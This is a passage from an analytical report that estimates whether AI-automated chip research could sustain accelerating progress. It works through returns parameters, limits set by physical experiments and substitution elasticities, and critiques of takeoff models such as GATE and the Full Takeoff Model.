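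AI systems could take over much of the analysis involved in improving yields, so an automated research force could still make these gains. But AI systems would need data on defects from real wafers, just as the engineers do. Adding analysts can help them learn more from each production run, but it cannot replace the runs.

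## Allowing for physical experiments

The historical estimates of r describe what happened when companies raised their whole research budgets, which paid for engineers, test wafers, machines and prototype runs. AI systems would multiply only the engineers' thinking. If extra thinking can partly make up for a fixed supply of experiments, an r of 5.2 still passes the threshold as long as thinking accounts for more than about a fifth of chip research. If thinking is a poor replacement for experiments, self-acceleration eventually stops however high r is.

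The 5.2 comes from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, in which a doubling of research spending meant roughly twice the people and twice the equipment. The data do not show what twice the people would have achieved without more equipment.

### What chip research needs besides thought

Chip research includes both designing circuits and developing the processes that manufacture them. Designers first describe the circuit in code, at the register-transfer level (RTL). Software turns the code into a layout of transistors and wires. Engineers then use simulation and mathematical proof to check that the chip will behave correctly and run fast enough. Nearly all of this work happens on computers, so better chips can make it possible to do more of it. Finally, the company sends the design to a factory, a step known as tape-out, and engineers test the chips that come back.

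Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, distinguishes the time needed to produce a candidate design, to establish that the design is acceptable, and to make or observe something physical. Speeding up only the first does not shorten the other two. Wang's example of fast iteration is a group that taped out eleven chips based on RISC-V, an open standard for processors, in five years, or about one every five and a half months.

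Commercial projects often need more than one attempt. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of integrated-circuit projects succeeded with their first silicon, and 75% ran behind schedule. The figures are rough, because a vendor sponsored the survey and companies reported their own results, but they suggest that better checking could save a good deal of factory time. If a project needs two factory runs of four months each, catching every error beforehand would save one run, but the project would still need four months for the other.

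Process development depends much more on physical work. Engineers run test wafers through machines that deposit, print and etch each layer, then measure the results with microscopes and electrical probes. They adjust the recipe and repeat the run until enough of the chips work. They also run finished chips at raised temperature and voltage for long periods to expose faults that would otherwise take years to appear.

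Davidson and colleagues treat chip technology as virtual, like software, so that better AI leads straightforwardly to better chips. This assumption fits chip design much better than process development. Since design has produced most of the recent gains in AI chips, a feedback loop that relied on it could run for a while with few new experiments. Once gains such as lower precision ran out, the loop would depend more on process development in the factory.

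### If thinking can partly replace experiments

Economists often combine two inputs with a Cobb–Douglas equation, in which each can replace the other to a moderate degree. For chip research:

I = L^α · K^(1−α)

L is the amount of thinking, K is the supply of physical inputs, and α is the cognitive share, between 0 and 1. Doubling both L and K doubles total research I, so the historical r still applies when they grow together. Doubling L alone multiplies I by 2^α, or about 1.5 if α is 0.6.

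Under full automation, L is proportional to price-performance A, as in the simple loop. If K stays fixed, research grows only in proportion to A^α, and the law of motion becomes:

growth rate of A = constant · A^(λα−β)

Growth accelerates when λα is larger than β. If we write r for λ/β, this condition becomes α·r > 1, so the cognitive share α must exceed 1/r.

| Estimate of r | Where it comes from | Cognitive share needed |
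|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | Chips in general, 1970–2018 | 0.15 |
| 5.2 | GPUs, 2006–2022 | 0.19 |
| 4.3 | Chips in general, 2008–2018 | 0.23 |
| 2.8 | GPUs, crediting part of the progress to production | 0.36 |
| 2.6 | Moore's law with Intel's research only | 0.39 |

(The Intel figure is 2.57 before rounding.)

If firms spend their budgets efficiently and this equation holds, α equals the fraction of research spending that goes on thinking. A 1% increase in thinking raises total research by α%, and a firm would keep moving money between people and equipment until an extra dollar spent on either brought the same improvement. A breakdown of R&D budgets would therefore give a rough estimate of α. Separating out the spending on thinking would take some care, because payroll includes technicians who operate machines, and equipment spending includes computers for simulation, which would get cheaper as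 chips improved.

If r is 5.2, the loop falls short of the threshold only if more than 81% of the research is physical. That is implausible for a company that designs chips and has them made elsewhere. It is more plausible for a factory developing a new process, but the relevant share is an average over all the research behind a chip. Davidson and colleagues assume a cognitive share of 60%, which would put every estimate in the table above the threshold.

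Passing the threshold by a smaller margin makes the acceleration gentler. With r = 5.2 and λ = 1, each doubling of price-performance takes 0.57 times as long as the last if thinking is the only input. Each takes 0.75 times as long if α is 0.6, and 0.93 times as long if α is 0.3.

Even below the threshold, the loop can raise the growth rate a good deal. Suppose α is only 0.1 and the supply of physical inputs grows by 5% a year. Growth in A then settles at a rate g that satisfies:

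g = r · (0.1 · g + 0.9 · 5%)

With r = 5.2, g is about 49% a year. If human research and physical inputs both grew at 5%, g would be 26%. Price-performance would double every 17 months instead of every 32, but its growth rate would not rise any further.

### If thinking is a poor replacement

Cobb–Douglas has a convenient property that may not be realistic. A laboratory with one test wafer could match any rival's results by thinking hard enough. Economists relax this assumption with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can take the place of another. Cobb–Douglas is the special case in which σ is 1. The general equation, with today's levels of L and K both set to 1, is:

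I = [α · L^ρ + (1−α) · K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative. L^ρ then shrinks towards zero as thinking increases, and with K fixed at 1, research can never exceed (1−α)^(1/ρ) times today's level. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the cognitive share is 0.6, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 0.4^(−1), so even an infinite number of AI researchers would do only 2.5 times as much research a year as the present workforce.

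Acceleration stops before research reaches the ceiling. As thinking becomes abundant, each extra 1% of it increases research by a smaller percentage. The loop accelerates only while that percentage, multiplied by r, is above 1%. A high r only delays the end of the acceleration.

The table uses a cognitive share of 0.6 and an r of 5.2. Its last column shows how soon, at the ceiling, researchers could do enough work for the roughly 11 doublings that conventional chips may have left. At this r, those doublings take 3.4 times all the chip research done so far. If cumulative research is now growing by 6% a year, that is about 57 years of work at the present rate.

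| σ | Ceiling on research, as a multiple of today's | Increase in thinking at which acceleration stops | Years to do the research for 11 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 39 | about 1,600-fold | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 8.5 | about 73-fold | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.3-fold | 23 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.6-fold | 45 |

These are minimum times, because they assume that research reaches its ceiling at once, that λ is 1 and that r does not fall. At σ = 0.8, the ceiling hardly matters, since researchers would run out of possible improvements to silicon first. At σ = 0.5, the work would take 23 years with unlimited thinking and today's equipment, compared with 25 years if there were no AI researchers and total research kept growing by 6% a year.

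The size of the initial AI workforce also matters. Suppose companies could run ten times as much AI thinking as human thinking on the day they automated chip research. At σ = 0.5, progress would jump but never accelerate afterwards, because the amount of thinking would already be past the 6.3-fold mark. Progress would then slow, because a nearly constant amount of research each year would add a smaller percentage to the total.

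The ceiling also depends on the cognitive share, α. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 5 if α is 0.8 and 1.4 if α is 0.3.

The same arithmetic applies to thinking that AI cannot yet do. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, models research fields from cancer treatment to software design. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. With σ at 0.5, AI with unlimited productivity at 90% of the tasks would speed up research at most tenfold, because the remaining 10% would limit the pace.

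### What anyone knows about the elasticity

Nobody appears to have estimated σ for chip research. Researchers cannot estimate it from long records of R&D spending if companies have always expanded staff and equipment together. Estimating it requires a period when one input became much cheaper relative to the other, because the resulting change in the mix of inputs shows how readily firms substitute one for the other.

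*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between R&D capital and R&D labour is 0.7 to 0.8 for research across the US economy, using data from 1968 to 2019 and patent applications as the measure of output. With a cognitive share of 0.6, that range puts the ceiling at 8.5 to 39 times today's research, so small errors in σ change the ceiling a lot. Chip research may also differ from the average. Over the period studied, the ratio of equipment to people changed far less than a thousandfold, so applying the estimate to an automated research force is a very long extrapolation.

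The other evidence concerns AI software, where experiments use computing power instead of wafers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates how the equation produces a ceiling, using an assumed rather than measured ρ of −0.2 (σ = 0.83). With that value, research can rise to at most about 32 times its starting level.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If computing and researchers are good substitutes, the laboratories should have used much more computing per researcher. Whitfill and Wu find that the laboratories did, and estimate σ at about 2.6, which would mean there is no ceiling.

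Whitfill and Wu then count experiments differently, dividing research computing by the computing needed to train a leading model. This gives the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. They use this measure because a laboratory learns most from experiments close to the size of its best models, and those models have grown enormously. By this count, experiments became more expensive, and the estimate of σ is about −0.1. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu lean towards this second version, though they had to guess at much of the data.

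A study of chips would face the same choice. Test wafers on an old process may be cheap and plentiful, but researchers learn much about the next process only from runs on the newest equipment. If those runs get more expensive with each generation, a fixed budget buys fewer of them as chips improve. Counting every wafer alike would then make the estimate of σ too high.

### Delays that extra researchers cannot remove

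Even a company with unlimited wafers would have to wait for experimental results, so what Ord calls the generation time has a minimum. Ord's proof about runaway growth treats the loop as a series of rounds, where round n takes time T_n and improves the technology by a finite amount.

If T_n never falls below some positive minimum, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and their finite gains cannot add up to infinity. Growth can therefore reach a mathematical singularity, meaning infinite A at a finite date, only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, which requires the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … to converge. The gains must also add up to infinity, but they need not grow from round to round.

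Ord gives two examples to show how little the size of the gains matters. If T_n shrinks as 1/n, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If T_n shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, the total time is finite, and a singularity occurs even if round n adds only 1/n to A. Solomonoff's loop also reaches infinity in finite time because each round takes half as long as the last.

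Chip development cannot follow that pattern, because part of each round is waiting. Suppose a new generation takes two years of thinking followed by one year of manufacturing and testing. AI researchers who think ten times as fast would shorten the round from 3 years to 1.2. Infinitely fast thinking would shorten it to one year, so development could be at most three times as fast. If each generation doubled price-performance, it could double at most once a year.

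The delay before a better chip helps its successors can also be longer than the gap between products. Manufacturers work on several generations at once, so a chip that goes on sale this year may arrive too late to help design the next one and contribute only to the one after that. Ord distinguishes the loop in which AI improves designs for an existing manufacturing process from the loop in which it develops new tools and processes. A round of design improvements can be much shorter, but Ord expects short loops to run out of gains quickly if the rest of the technology stays the same.

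Progress can still be very fast without a singularity. For example, the simple loop could have r = 5, λ = 1, no need for physical inputs, and rounds that always last one year. If each new generation of chips replaces the whole research fleet and the first round doubles price-performance, the law of motion implies that the second round would multiply it by about 3.2, the third by 12 and the fourth by several thousand. A could never become infinite in this example, but it would pass the estimated physical ceiling for conventional chips in the fourth year.

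A minimum generation time therefore limits the pace only if the gain from each generation is also limited. Chips will probably follow the pattern that Ord finds plausible, a fixed proportional gain in each round, because engineers can reliably combine only a limited number of untested changes in one process and can't apply what they learn from the first wafers until the next run.

Ord also warns that returns measured over a limited range cannot show whether growth will reach a singularity, because that depends on the returns along the whole path. An r above 1 in past data is still evidence that an automated loop would accelerate for a time, but it doesn't show how far the acceleration would go.

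### Getting more out of the laboratory

AI researchers might need fewer experiments because they choose them better. Suppose one experiment in ten now produces something useful. If better planning raised this to one in two, the same equipment would produce five times as much progress. Perfect planning would produce ten times as much, and further gains would require each experiment to reveal more. Choosing experiments better is one way to substitute thinking for equipment, so an estimate of σ should already reflect it. But past data could not reflect planning by researchers far more capable than people.

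Simulation turns a physical task into a computing task, which gets cheaper as chips improve. In the equations, this raises the cognitive share. At σ = 0.5, raising the share from 0.6 to 0.8 doubles the ceiling on research from 2.5 to 5. Chip designers already rely heavily on simulation. FireSim, for example, uses reprogrammable chips to simulate a complete computer system cycle by cycle. But a simulation is only as accurate as its model. Wang makes this point about formal proofs, which can show that a modelled circuit has some property, but not that the model is faithful or that the engineers specified the right property. The problem is more serious for a new material or manufacturing step, because researchers need measurements before they can build a reliable model.

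More laboratories would help in a different way, by letting researchers run tests at the same time. Suppose engineers are looking for the best of 1,000 settings on a machine, and each test shows whether the best setting is higher or lower than the one they tried. Each round of tests takes three months, so the total search time depends on how many tests they can run at once.

| Tests in each round | Rounds needed | Total tests | Time |
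|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 months |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 9 months |
| 99 | 2 | 198 | 6 months |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 3 months |

The first few extra machines account for most of the time saved. After that, each further saving takes far more equipment, and the search always takes at least one round. A real process has many settings that affect one another, so the savings would follow this pattern less closely.

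How fast companies could add laboratories is uncertain. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* lists precedents for rapid growth in inflation-adjusted research spending. ASML's R&D grew by 17% a year between 2016 and 2021, and NVIDIA's by 19%. US government spending on space research grew by 36% a year between 1954 and 1966, from a small base. These figures cover whole budgets, and specialised equipment may be harder to expand than staff.

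If thinking is unlimited but substitutes poorly for experiments, total research grows only as fast as the supply of physical inputs. If that supply grew by 17% a year, price-performance growth would eventually settle at 88% a year, the rate in Davidson's forecast. Further acceleration would require the supply of laboratories to grow faster and faster, for example because better chips brought in more money to build them, or because robots built them.

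Robots could also take over physical tasks in the laboratory. In their 2026 model of automated research, Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. By the ceiling formula with σ = 0.5, research can rise up to 10-fold if 90% of the inputs expand without limit, and up to 100-fold if 99% do, so fast enough automation keeps raising the ceiling before research reaches it. But automating physical work requires machines as well as software, and building machines takes time and materials. Robots also can't speed up every physical process. They can load a furnace at any hour, but they can't halve the time a wafer needs to heat evenly.

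### Evidence from AI in chip design

Companies already sell AI agents for chip design. Wang reviews recent announcements from the three main suppliers of design software. Synopsys reports a speedup of up to 50 times in one workflow, which runs from the start of a task to RTL code that has passed its checks. Cadence reports higher productivity on selected early design tasks, and Siemens has added agents that help plan, run and debug verification.

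These claims concern parts of a project, and Wang cautions against multiplying them or comparing them directly, because the companies use different tasks and starting points. If the workflow that Synopsys measured took up a fifth of a project's time, a 50-fold gain would shorten the whole project by just under 20%. Wang knows of no comparable public record of how quickly hardware teams get changes designed, checked and accepted, so it is unclear how much AI has shortened complete projects.

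Producing designs faster may even slow a team down. An agent can generate more variants than engineers can review or computers can check, so good designs wait behind bad ones. Wang also doubts that using several AI agents as independent reviewers solves the problem. The agents may have learned from similar data or rely on the same mistaken specification, so repeating a flawed check with more of them adds little confidence. This is one way λ could be low for an automated workforce.

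Benchmarks have become more demanding. VerilogEval, an early one, tests whether a model can write small pieces of hardware code that behave correctly. HWE-Bench tests whether agents can repair bugs in existing hardware projects, and CLOSER-Bench covers the design process from specification to physical layout, with a limited budget for running tools. Wang notes that success on such benchmarks does not show that a manufactured chip will work. Neither the benchmarks nor the suppliers' announcements measure how much AI can speed up the development of a manufacturing process, where the shortage of experiments is likely to matter most.

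## The values used in takeoff and growth models

Forecasters who model chip research have mostly used Davidson's GPU estimate of 5.2 for its returns. Their chip loops still behave very differently, because each model adjusts differently for parallel work, physical inputs and the limits of silicon. With the default settings in *GATE*, a fully automated chip loop would never accelerate, even though λ/β is above one.

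| Source | λ/β for chips | λ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law study, baseline | 5.1 | 1 | Transistor counts and the R&D of 41 firms |
| Davidson, chips in general, 1970–2018 | 6.7 | Not needed | FLOP per dollar at three dates, and a narrower version of the same R&D data |
| Davidson, GPUs, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | Not needed | Prices and speeds of 470 GPUs, and the narrower R&D data |
| Full Takeoff Model | 5.2, falling towards zero | Below 1 | Davidson's GPU estimate |
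| Forethought note, all research inputs | 5 | Not given | Davidson's GPU estimate |
| Forethought note, thinking only | 3 | Not given | The same, times a 60% cognitive share |
| *GATE*, research labour | 5.2 | 0.4 | Davidson's GPU estimate, with λ from a chess program |
| *GATE*, research spending | 1.8 | 0.14 | The same, with λ reduced again |

### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's 2023 model estimates how long AI would take to go from first having a large effect on the economy to being able to do all the work in it. According to a summary by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published the report, Davidson first estimates how much more capable AI has to become. The model then simulates how quickly software research, chip research and higher spending on training runs would bring AI to that level. It measures all three in effective compute, which is physical computing multiplied by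 software efficiency. For example, one FLOP of training with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software.

In this model, the r for chip research starts at 5.2 and falls towards zero as chips approach their physical limits. Acceleration from better chips is therefore temporary, whatever the model's other settings. The model also includes a delay for building chip factories.

Chips are only one of three sources of effective compute, which limits how much the length of the takeoff depends on r. Suppose the takeoff requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, software improves by 70% a year, and spending on training grows by 50% a year. If cumulative chip research grows by 5.4% a year and r is 5.2, better chips add another 28% a year, and the takeoff lasts 6.2 years. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

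| r for chips | Growth in price-performance | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 38% a year | 5.8 years |
| 5.2 | 28% a year | 6.2 years |
| 4.3 | 23% a year | 6.4 years |
| 1 | 5% a year | 7.3 years |

This illustration leaves out the feedback from AI to research, which would make r matter more. If AI raised the growth of cumulative chip research to 30% a year, price-performance would grow by 129% a year with an r of 4.3 and 213% with an r of 7.1.

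*GATE* gives Davidson's range for hardware returns as 4.3 to 7.1. The two ends match Davidson's results for chips in general in 2008–2018 and 1970–2008, so the range seems to show how much returns differed between the two periods. It is not a confidence interval around the GPU estimate, and it doesn't account for errors in the research data that affect both periods.

The Full Takeoff Model also discounts parallel work. Modellers who do this can easily count the same duplication twice, because the estimate of 5.2 already reflects any duplication among researchers between 2006 and 2022. If λ is 0.5, for example, a modeller has to raise the total of discounted research to the power 10.4 to keep r at 5.2.

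### Forethought's chain from 5 to 4

In their March 2025 note for Forethought, a research organisation, Davidson and colleagues start from the same estimate, about 5 for all research inputs, and multiply it by a cognitive share of 60% to get 3. They double this to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models, then lower it to 4 because returns fall over time. They put the probability that the chip technology loop would accelerate on its own at "very roughly" 65%. They call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

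Multiplying by the cognitive share lowers the value from 5 to 3. This removes the contribution of equipment, because the note's scenario doubles only the number of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* makes the same point about the Moore's law study, where research spending covers both labour and capital, so r is lower if only labour grows.

The 60% share is assumed without a cited source, and it applies only to the first increase in thinking. If thinking substitutes poorly for experiments (σ = 0.5), a tenfold increase in thinking with no added equipment lowers the effective share from 60% to 13%, and the value of 3 falls to 0.65.

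By contrast, dividing research spending by wages instead of consumer prices raises the GPU estimate to about 8.2, and 60% of that is 4.9.

The note also describes the 5 as covering both cheaper chips and better energy efficiency, although the GPU prices behind it leave out electricity.

The step from 3 to 6 has the largest effect. In the simple loop, chips that are twice as good run twice as many AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues add that a company can use the better chips to train a larger model, whose copies do better research. They cite Davidson's earlier estimate that each doubling of the size of a training run gives one to two doublings of output per FLOP, and use the lower end. Twice as many FLOP, each producing twice as much, produce four times as much research, which is two doublings instead of one.

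In symbols, suppose output per FLOP grows in proportion to A^m, where A is price-performance. Research labour then grows in proportion to A^(1+m), and the loop accelerates when:

(1 + m) · α · r > 1

The note's step corresponds to m = 1. The formula counts both benefits correctly, as long as the company spends constant sums on training and on running its models. But the 6 now measures how often the output of the AI workforce doubles, not how often chips double, so it should not be compared with the 5.2 or used to forecast price-performance.

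Some evidence supports an m of 1 or more. *GATE* cites work by Villalobos and Atkinson on the trade-off between training and running a model. Matching a tenfold increase in training takes 10 to 100 times as much computation on each task. Doubling the training run is therefore worth two to four times as much computation when the model runs, the same range as Davidson's. Researchers have measured the trade-off only over a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that, a small model cannot match a large one however long it runs, which would make capability even more valuable.

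*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly objects to treating greater capability as equivalent to more researchers. If more researchers could always make up for less able ones, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper rejects this as implausible. If the paper is right, an increase in capability could be worth far more than a doubling of the workforce.

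Nobody has measured m for chip research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which is equivalent to m = 1, and calls the assumption potentially questionable.

Larger models also take more computation to run. If a laboratory doubles its training computation and splits the increase equally between a larger model and more data, the model needs about 1.4 times as much computation to produce each word. For output per FLOP to double, each word would have to contribute 2.8 times as much to the research. That is hard to achieve in chip research, where test wafers are often the slowest step. The gain is also delayed, because the company has to buy the chips and then train the model, which can take three months or more.

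Davidson and colleagues reduce r by a third, from 6 to 4, because the easiest improvements come first, but they don't calculate the size of the reduction. Whether a third is enough depends on when AI takes over the research. If r fell linearly to zero over the 11 or so doublings that conventional chips may have left, it would lose a third of its value in about 3.7 doublings, or about six years at the recent pace of one doubling every 1.7 years. If AI took over much later than that, the starting value of r would be lower than 4.

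They then allow for a further reduction, because many experts think the current type of chip is close to fundamental limits. They do not quantify this reduction, but still expect r to be comfortably above one.

The next table changes one or more steps and keeps the others, including the one-third reduction.

| Change to the calculation | Final value |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| Divide research spending by wages (start from 8.2) | 6.6 |
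| Credit part of past progress to production (start from 2.8) | 2.2 |
| Cognitive share of 30% | 2.0 |
| No benefit from more capable models | 2.0 |
| Start from 2.8, with no benefit from capability | 1.1 |
| Cognitive share of 30%, with no benefit from capability | 1.0 |
| Start from 2.8, cognitive share of 30%, no benefit from capability | 0.6 |

No single change brings the result below one. But without the doubling for capability, one more unfavourable assumption would eliminate the remaining margin.

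A central value of 4 for r would normally suggest more than a 65% chance that r exceeds one. If there is a two-thirds chance that the true value lies within a factor of three of 4, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r exceeds one is about 90%. Widening the curve alone would lower that to 65% only if there were about a one-in-three chance that 4 is wrong by a factor of more than 36.

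The 65% makes more sense if it includes doubt about the model itself. For example, a 28% chance that the loop fails for reasons outside the calculation, combined with a 90% chance of acceleration otherwise, gives 65%. Davidson and colleagues mention two such reasons: extra computing might not produce extra intelligence, or extra intelligence might not help much with research because other bottlenecks already limit it. Their probability excludes regulation and other human constraints, and they say the overall likelihood of acceleration is lower.

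### How GATE turns 5.2 into 1.8

*GATE* models progress in chips as a function of research spending. AI contributes by raising economic output, part of which pays for more research, and the model has no separate term for AI researchers. It doesn't need a cognitive share because the spending covers equipment as well as thinking. The model doesn't directly test whether AI researchers could sustain self-accelerating progress in chips, but its parameters show how much that depends on λ.

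*GATE* sets λ for spending at 0.14 by default. This is the λ for research labour, 0.4, multiplied by 0.35 because labour rises less than proportionally with spending. To get β, which it calls φ, *GATE* divides 0.4 by Davidson's value of 5.2, giving 0.077. But its equation for chip progress uses the λ of 0.14, so r is 0.14 divided by 0.077, or 1.8.

The 5.2 was already a return on spending, so it includes any loss in converting money into labour. With a λ of 0.14, β would have to be 0.14/5.2, or 0.027, to reproduce this figure. The default settings therefore apply the 0.35 a second time, which makes their returns to spending almost two thirds lower than those reported in their source.

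The discrepancy has little effect at the start of a simulation, because *GATE* sets the constant θ so that price-performance initially grows at 27.5% a year. If research spending keeps growing by 5.4% a year, an r of 5.2 sustains roughly that rate. With an r of 1.8, growth should eventually settle at about 10%, but after 20 years it would still be 22%, before any slowdown from physical limits. Because λ and β are both low, progress responds weakly to extra research and slows only gradually without it.

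A low λ matters more when research expands quickly, as it would under automation. The table shows the immediate effect of raising annual research, starting from 27.5% growth.

| λ | Growth with twice the research | Growth with 100 times the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 30% a year | 52% a year |
| 0.4 | 36% a year | 174% a year |
| 1 | 55% a year | 2,750% a year |

The right value of λ depends on where the added labour comes from. If it comes from AI systems running on purchased chips, doubling the spending roughly doubles the labour, so the 0.35 no longer applies, leaving only the 0.4 from the chess program. *GATE* allows λ to range from 0.0625 to 1.

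It also allows β to range from 0.01 to 1, so varying λ and β separately could give an r as low as 0.06 or as high as 100. Exploring uncertainty about λ without changing the measured returns requires changing β in proportion.

### What the ceiling does to the loop

*GATE* caps the price-performance of chips at 10²³ FLOP a year per dollar, which is 100,000 times the starting value, or about 16.6 doublings above it. It multiplies the growth rate of price-performance by the fraction of those doublings that remain, so after half of them, chips improve half as fast as they would without the cap, given the same research.

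This slowdown works against the loop from the beginning. With n doublings left, each further doubling reduces the growth rate by a fraction of roughly 1/n. The loop raises it by a factor of 2^(λ−β). In a closed loop where research grows in proportion to price-performance, acceleration therefore continues only while:

n > 1 / (0.69 · (λ − β))

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A value of λ/β above one is no longer enough, because λ must exceed β by enough to outweigh the effect of the approaching limit.

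| λ | β | λ/β | Doublings left when acceleration stops | Doublings that accelerate, out of 16.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.077 | 1.8 | 23 | None |
| 0.14 | 0.027 | 5.2 | 13 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.077 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 15 |

The first row uses the default values for research spending. The loop accelerates only if it is at least 23 doublings from the ceiling, and it starts 16.6 away, so it does not accelerate. In the other three rows r is 5.2, but the acceleration lasts anywhere from 4 to 15 doublings. In a model with a ceiling, λ affects how long acceleration lasts as well as how sharp it is.

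The ceiling is probably too high. *GATE* starts from the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, but calculates the maximum from an energy efficiency estimated for 4-bit numbers. It also gives a 16-bit estimate, which is about 17 times lower. Using that estimate would put the ceiling about 11,000 times above the starting point, or 13.4 doublings away, and leave less than one doubling of acceleration in the second row of the table.

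The calculation also assumes that electricity falls to one cent per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of today's price. At today's price, the 16-bit ceiling is only about ten doublings away, close to the 11 calculated earlier from Ho and colleagues' energy limit. *GATE* uses the same limit, so the match is not independent confirmation. *GATE* allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction.

### The cost of installing better chips

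The physical constraints in *GATE* apply mainly to building and installing chips. In the model, existing hardware loses 30% of its capacity each year through wear and obsolescence, and adding as much computing in a year as already exists costs ten times as much per unit as expanding very slowly.

The formula measures expansion in computing power rather than the number of chips, so it penalises better chips in the same way as more chips. Suppose companies add computing equal to the whole existing stock each year, and price-performance suddenly doubles. With unchanged spending, they would at first add only about 28% more computing than before, because the model treats the improvement as a much faster expansion.

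This penalty stays constant as the stock grows if price-performance rises at a steady rate, and increases if progress accelerates. That is reasonable if better chips need new factories and cooling systems, but too strict if a company can make the new design on an existing production line and install it in the same racks. Part of the recent gains from lower precision and specialised circuits came this second way.

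### Models that leave chip research out

Recent work on automated AI research has mostly focused on software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* does so because better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. It therefore gives no value for chip returns, though it notes that AI-driven hardware improvements would make an intelligence explosion more likely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also describes a software loop, in which greater efficiency yields more research labour from the same amount of computing.

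Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, hold computing fixed in their baseline model. They also add economic loops, in which more capable AI raises output and the extra output pays for more computing. In these loops, computing grows one-for-one with investment, so a company gets more chips by spending more, without any research that makes the chips better. They concentrate on the simpler model in their calibration, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Their tentative finding that today's feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration is therefore weak evidence about chip research.

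Cunningham and colleagues write that the relevant elasticity is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which could easily mislead someone looking for a chip value. They mean the effect of a technology's level on its own rate of improvement with the number of researchers held constant, which is 1 − β in the notation used here. For chips, β is 0.2, so this elasticity is 0.8. If AI systems do the research and their number grows with price-performance, λ is added to this figure. With a λ of 1, the total is 1.8, well above the paper's threshold of one.

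Unlike the models that focus on software, the 2026 growth model by Davidson and colleagues also includes hardware research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Automating 5% of chip research would not be enough for it to sustain its own acceleration. If thinking and equipment combine as in the Cobb–Douglas equation, and AI supplies 5% of the inputs to chip research, an r of 5.2 falls to 0.26. That much automation can still help when sectors are linked, because better chips also make software research more productive.

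### Few of the estimates are independent

The Full Takeoff Model, *GATE* and the Forethought note all start with an r of about 5, based on the same measurement, so averaging their values would not reduce the uncertainty. If cumulative research grew by 7% a year between 2006 and 2022, instead of the 5.4% Davidson estimated, all three would have to start from 4.

The Moore's law study is only partly independent of Davidson's estimate, which uses the study's research data. If the study missed research in the early years, or counted R&D unrelated to processors, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. The two estimates, 5.1 and 5.2, are also this close because differences in their methods offset each other.

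The calculations for 2023 to 2025 use new evidence on the prices, performance and sales of AI chips. Their research growth rates are based partly on more recent R&D totals, but the lower rate still starts from Davidson's 5.4%. An independent estimate would need a new count of several decades of chip research, including the work of equipment makers and contract manufacturers.

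## Adding the software loop

Better AI software also lets AI systems do more research, because a more efficient model can do more work on the same chips. In the simplest model, software and chip research accelerate together when their returns parameters add up to more than one, even if each is below one. Central estimates for software are mostly near one, so the two loops could accelerate together even with very low returns to chip research. However, much of the possible improvement in software could happen before the first AI-designed chips arrive in large numbers, and adding today's two values would then be misleading.

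### Deriving the joint threshold

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it gets out of a given amount of computing, and let A be the price-performance of chips, as before. If spending on chips is constant, AI research labour L is proportional to S × A. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors:

growth of L = growth of S + growth of A

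Call the returns to software research r_s and the returns to chip research r_h (for hardware). On a steady path, each technology grows at its own returns parameter times the growth rate of research labour:

growth of S = r_s · (growth of L)

growth of A = r_h · (growth of L)

Adding these two lines gives:

growth of L = (r_s + r_h) · (growth of L)

Steady growth is therefore possible only if r_s + r_h = 1. If the sum is higher, labour produces enough progress to speed up its own growth, and if it is lower, growth fades.

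Suppose r_s is 0.5 and r_h is 0.6, and research labour is growing by 10% a year. This sustains growth of 5% a year in software and 6% in chips, which together make labour grow by 11%, so the combined loop accelerates. Neither loop would accelerate alone. If chips stopped improving, labour would grow by only 5%, which would slow software further. Chips would slow in the same way if software stopped improving.

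The acceleration in this example is slight. With λ = 1 in both fields, the combined loop follows the same formula as a single loop, with r_s + r_h in place of r. Each doubling of research labour takes 0.94 times as long as the last, so the doubling time halves only after 11 doublings, when AI labour has grown about 2,000-fold. Lowering r_h from 0.6 to 0.5 would remove the acceleration.

### Estimates for software

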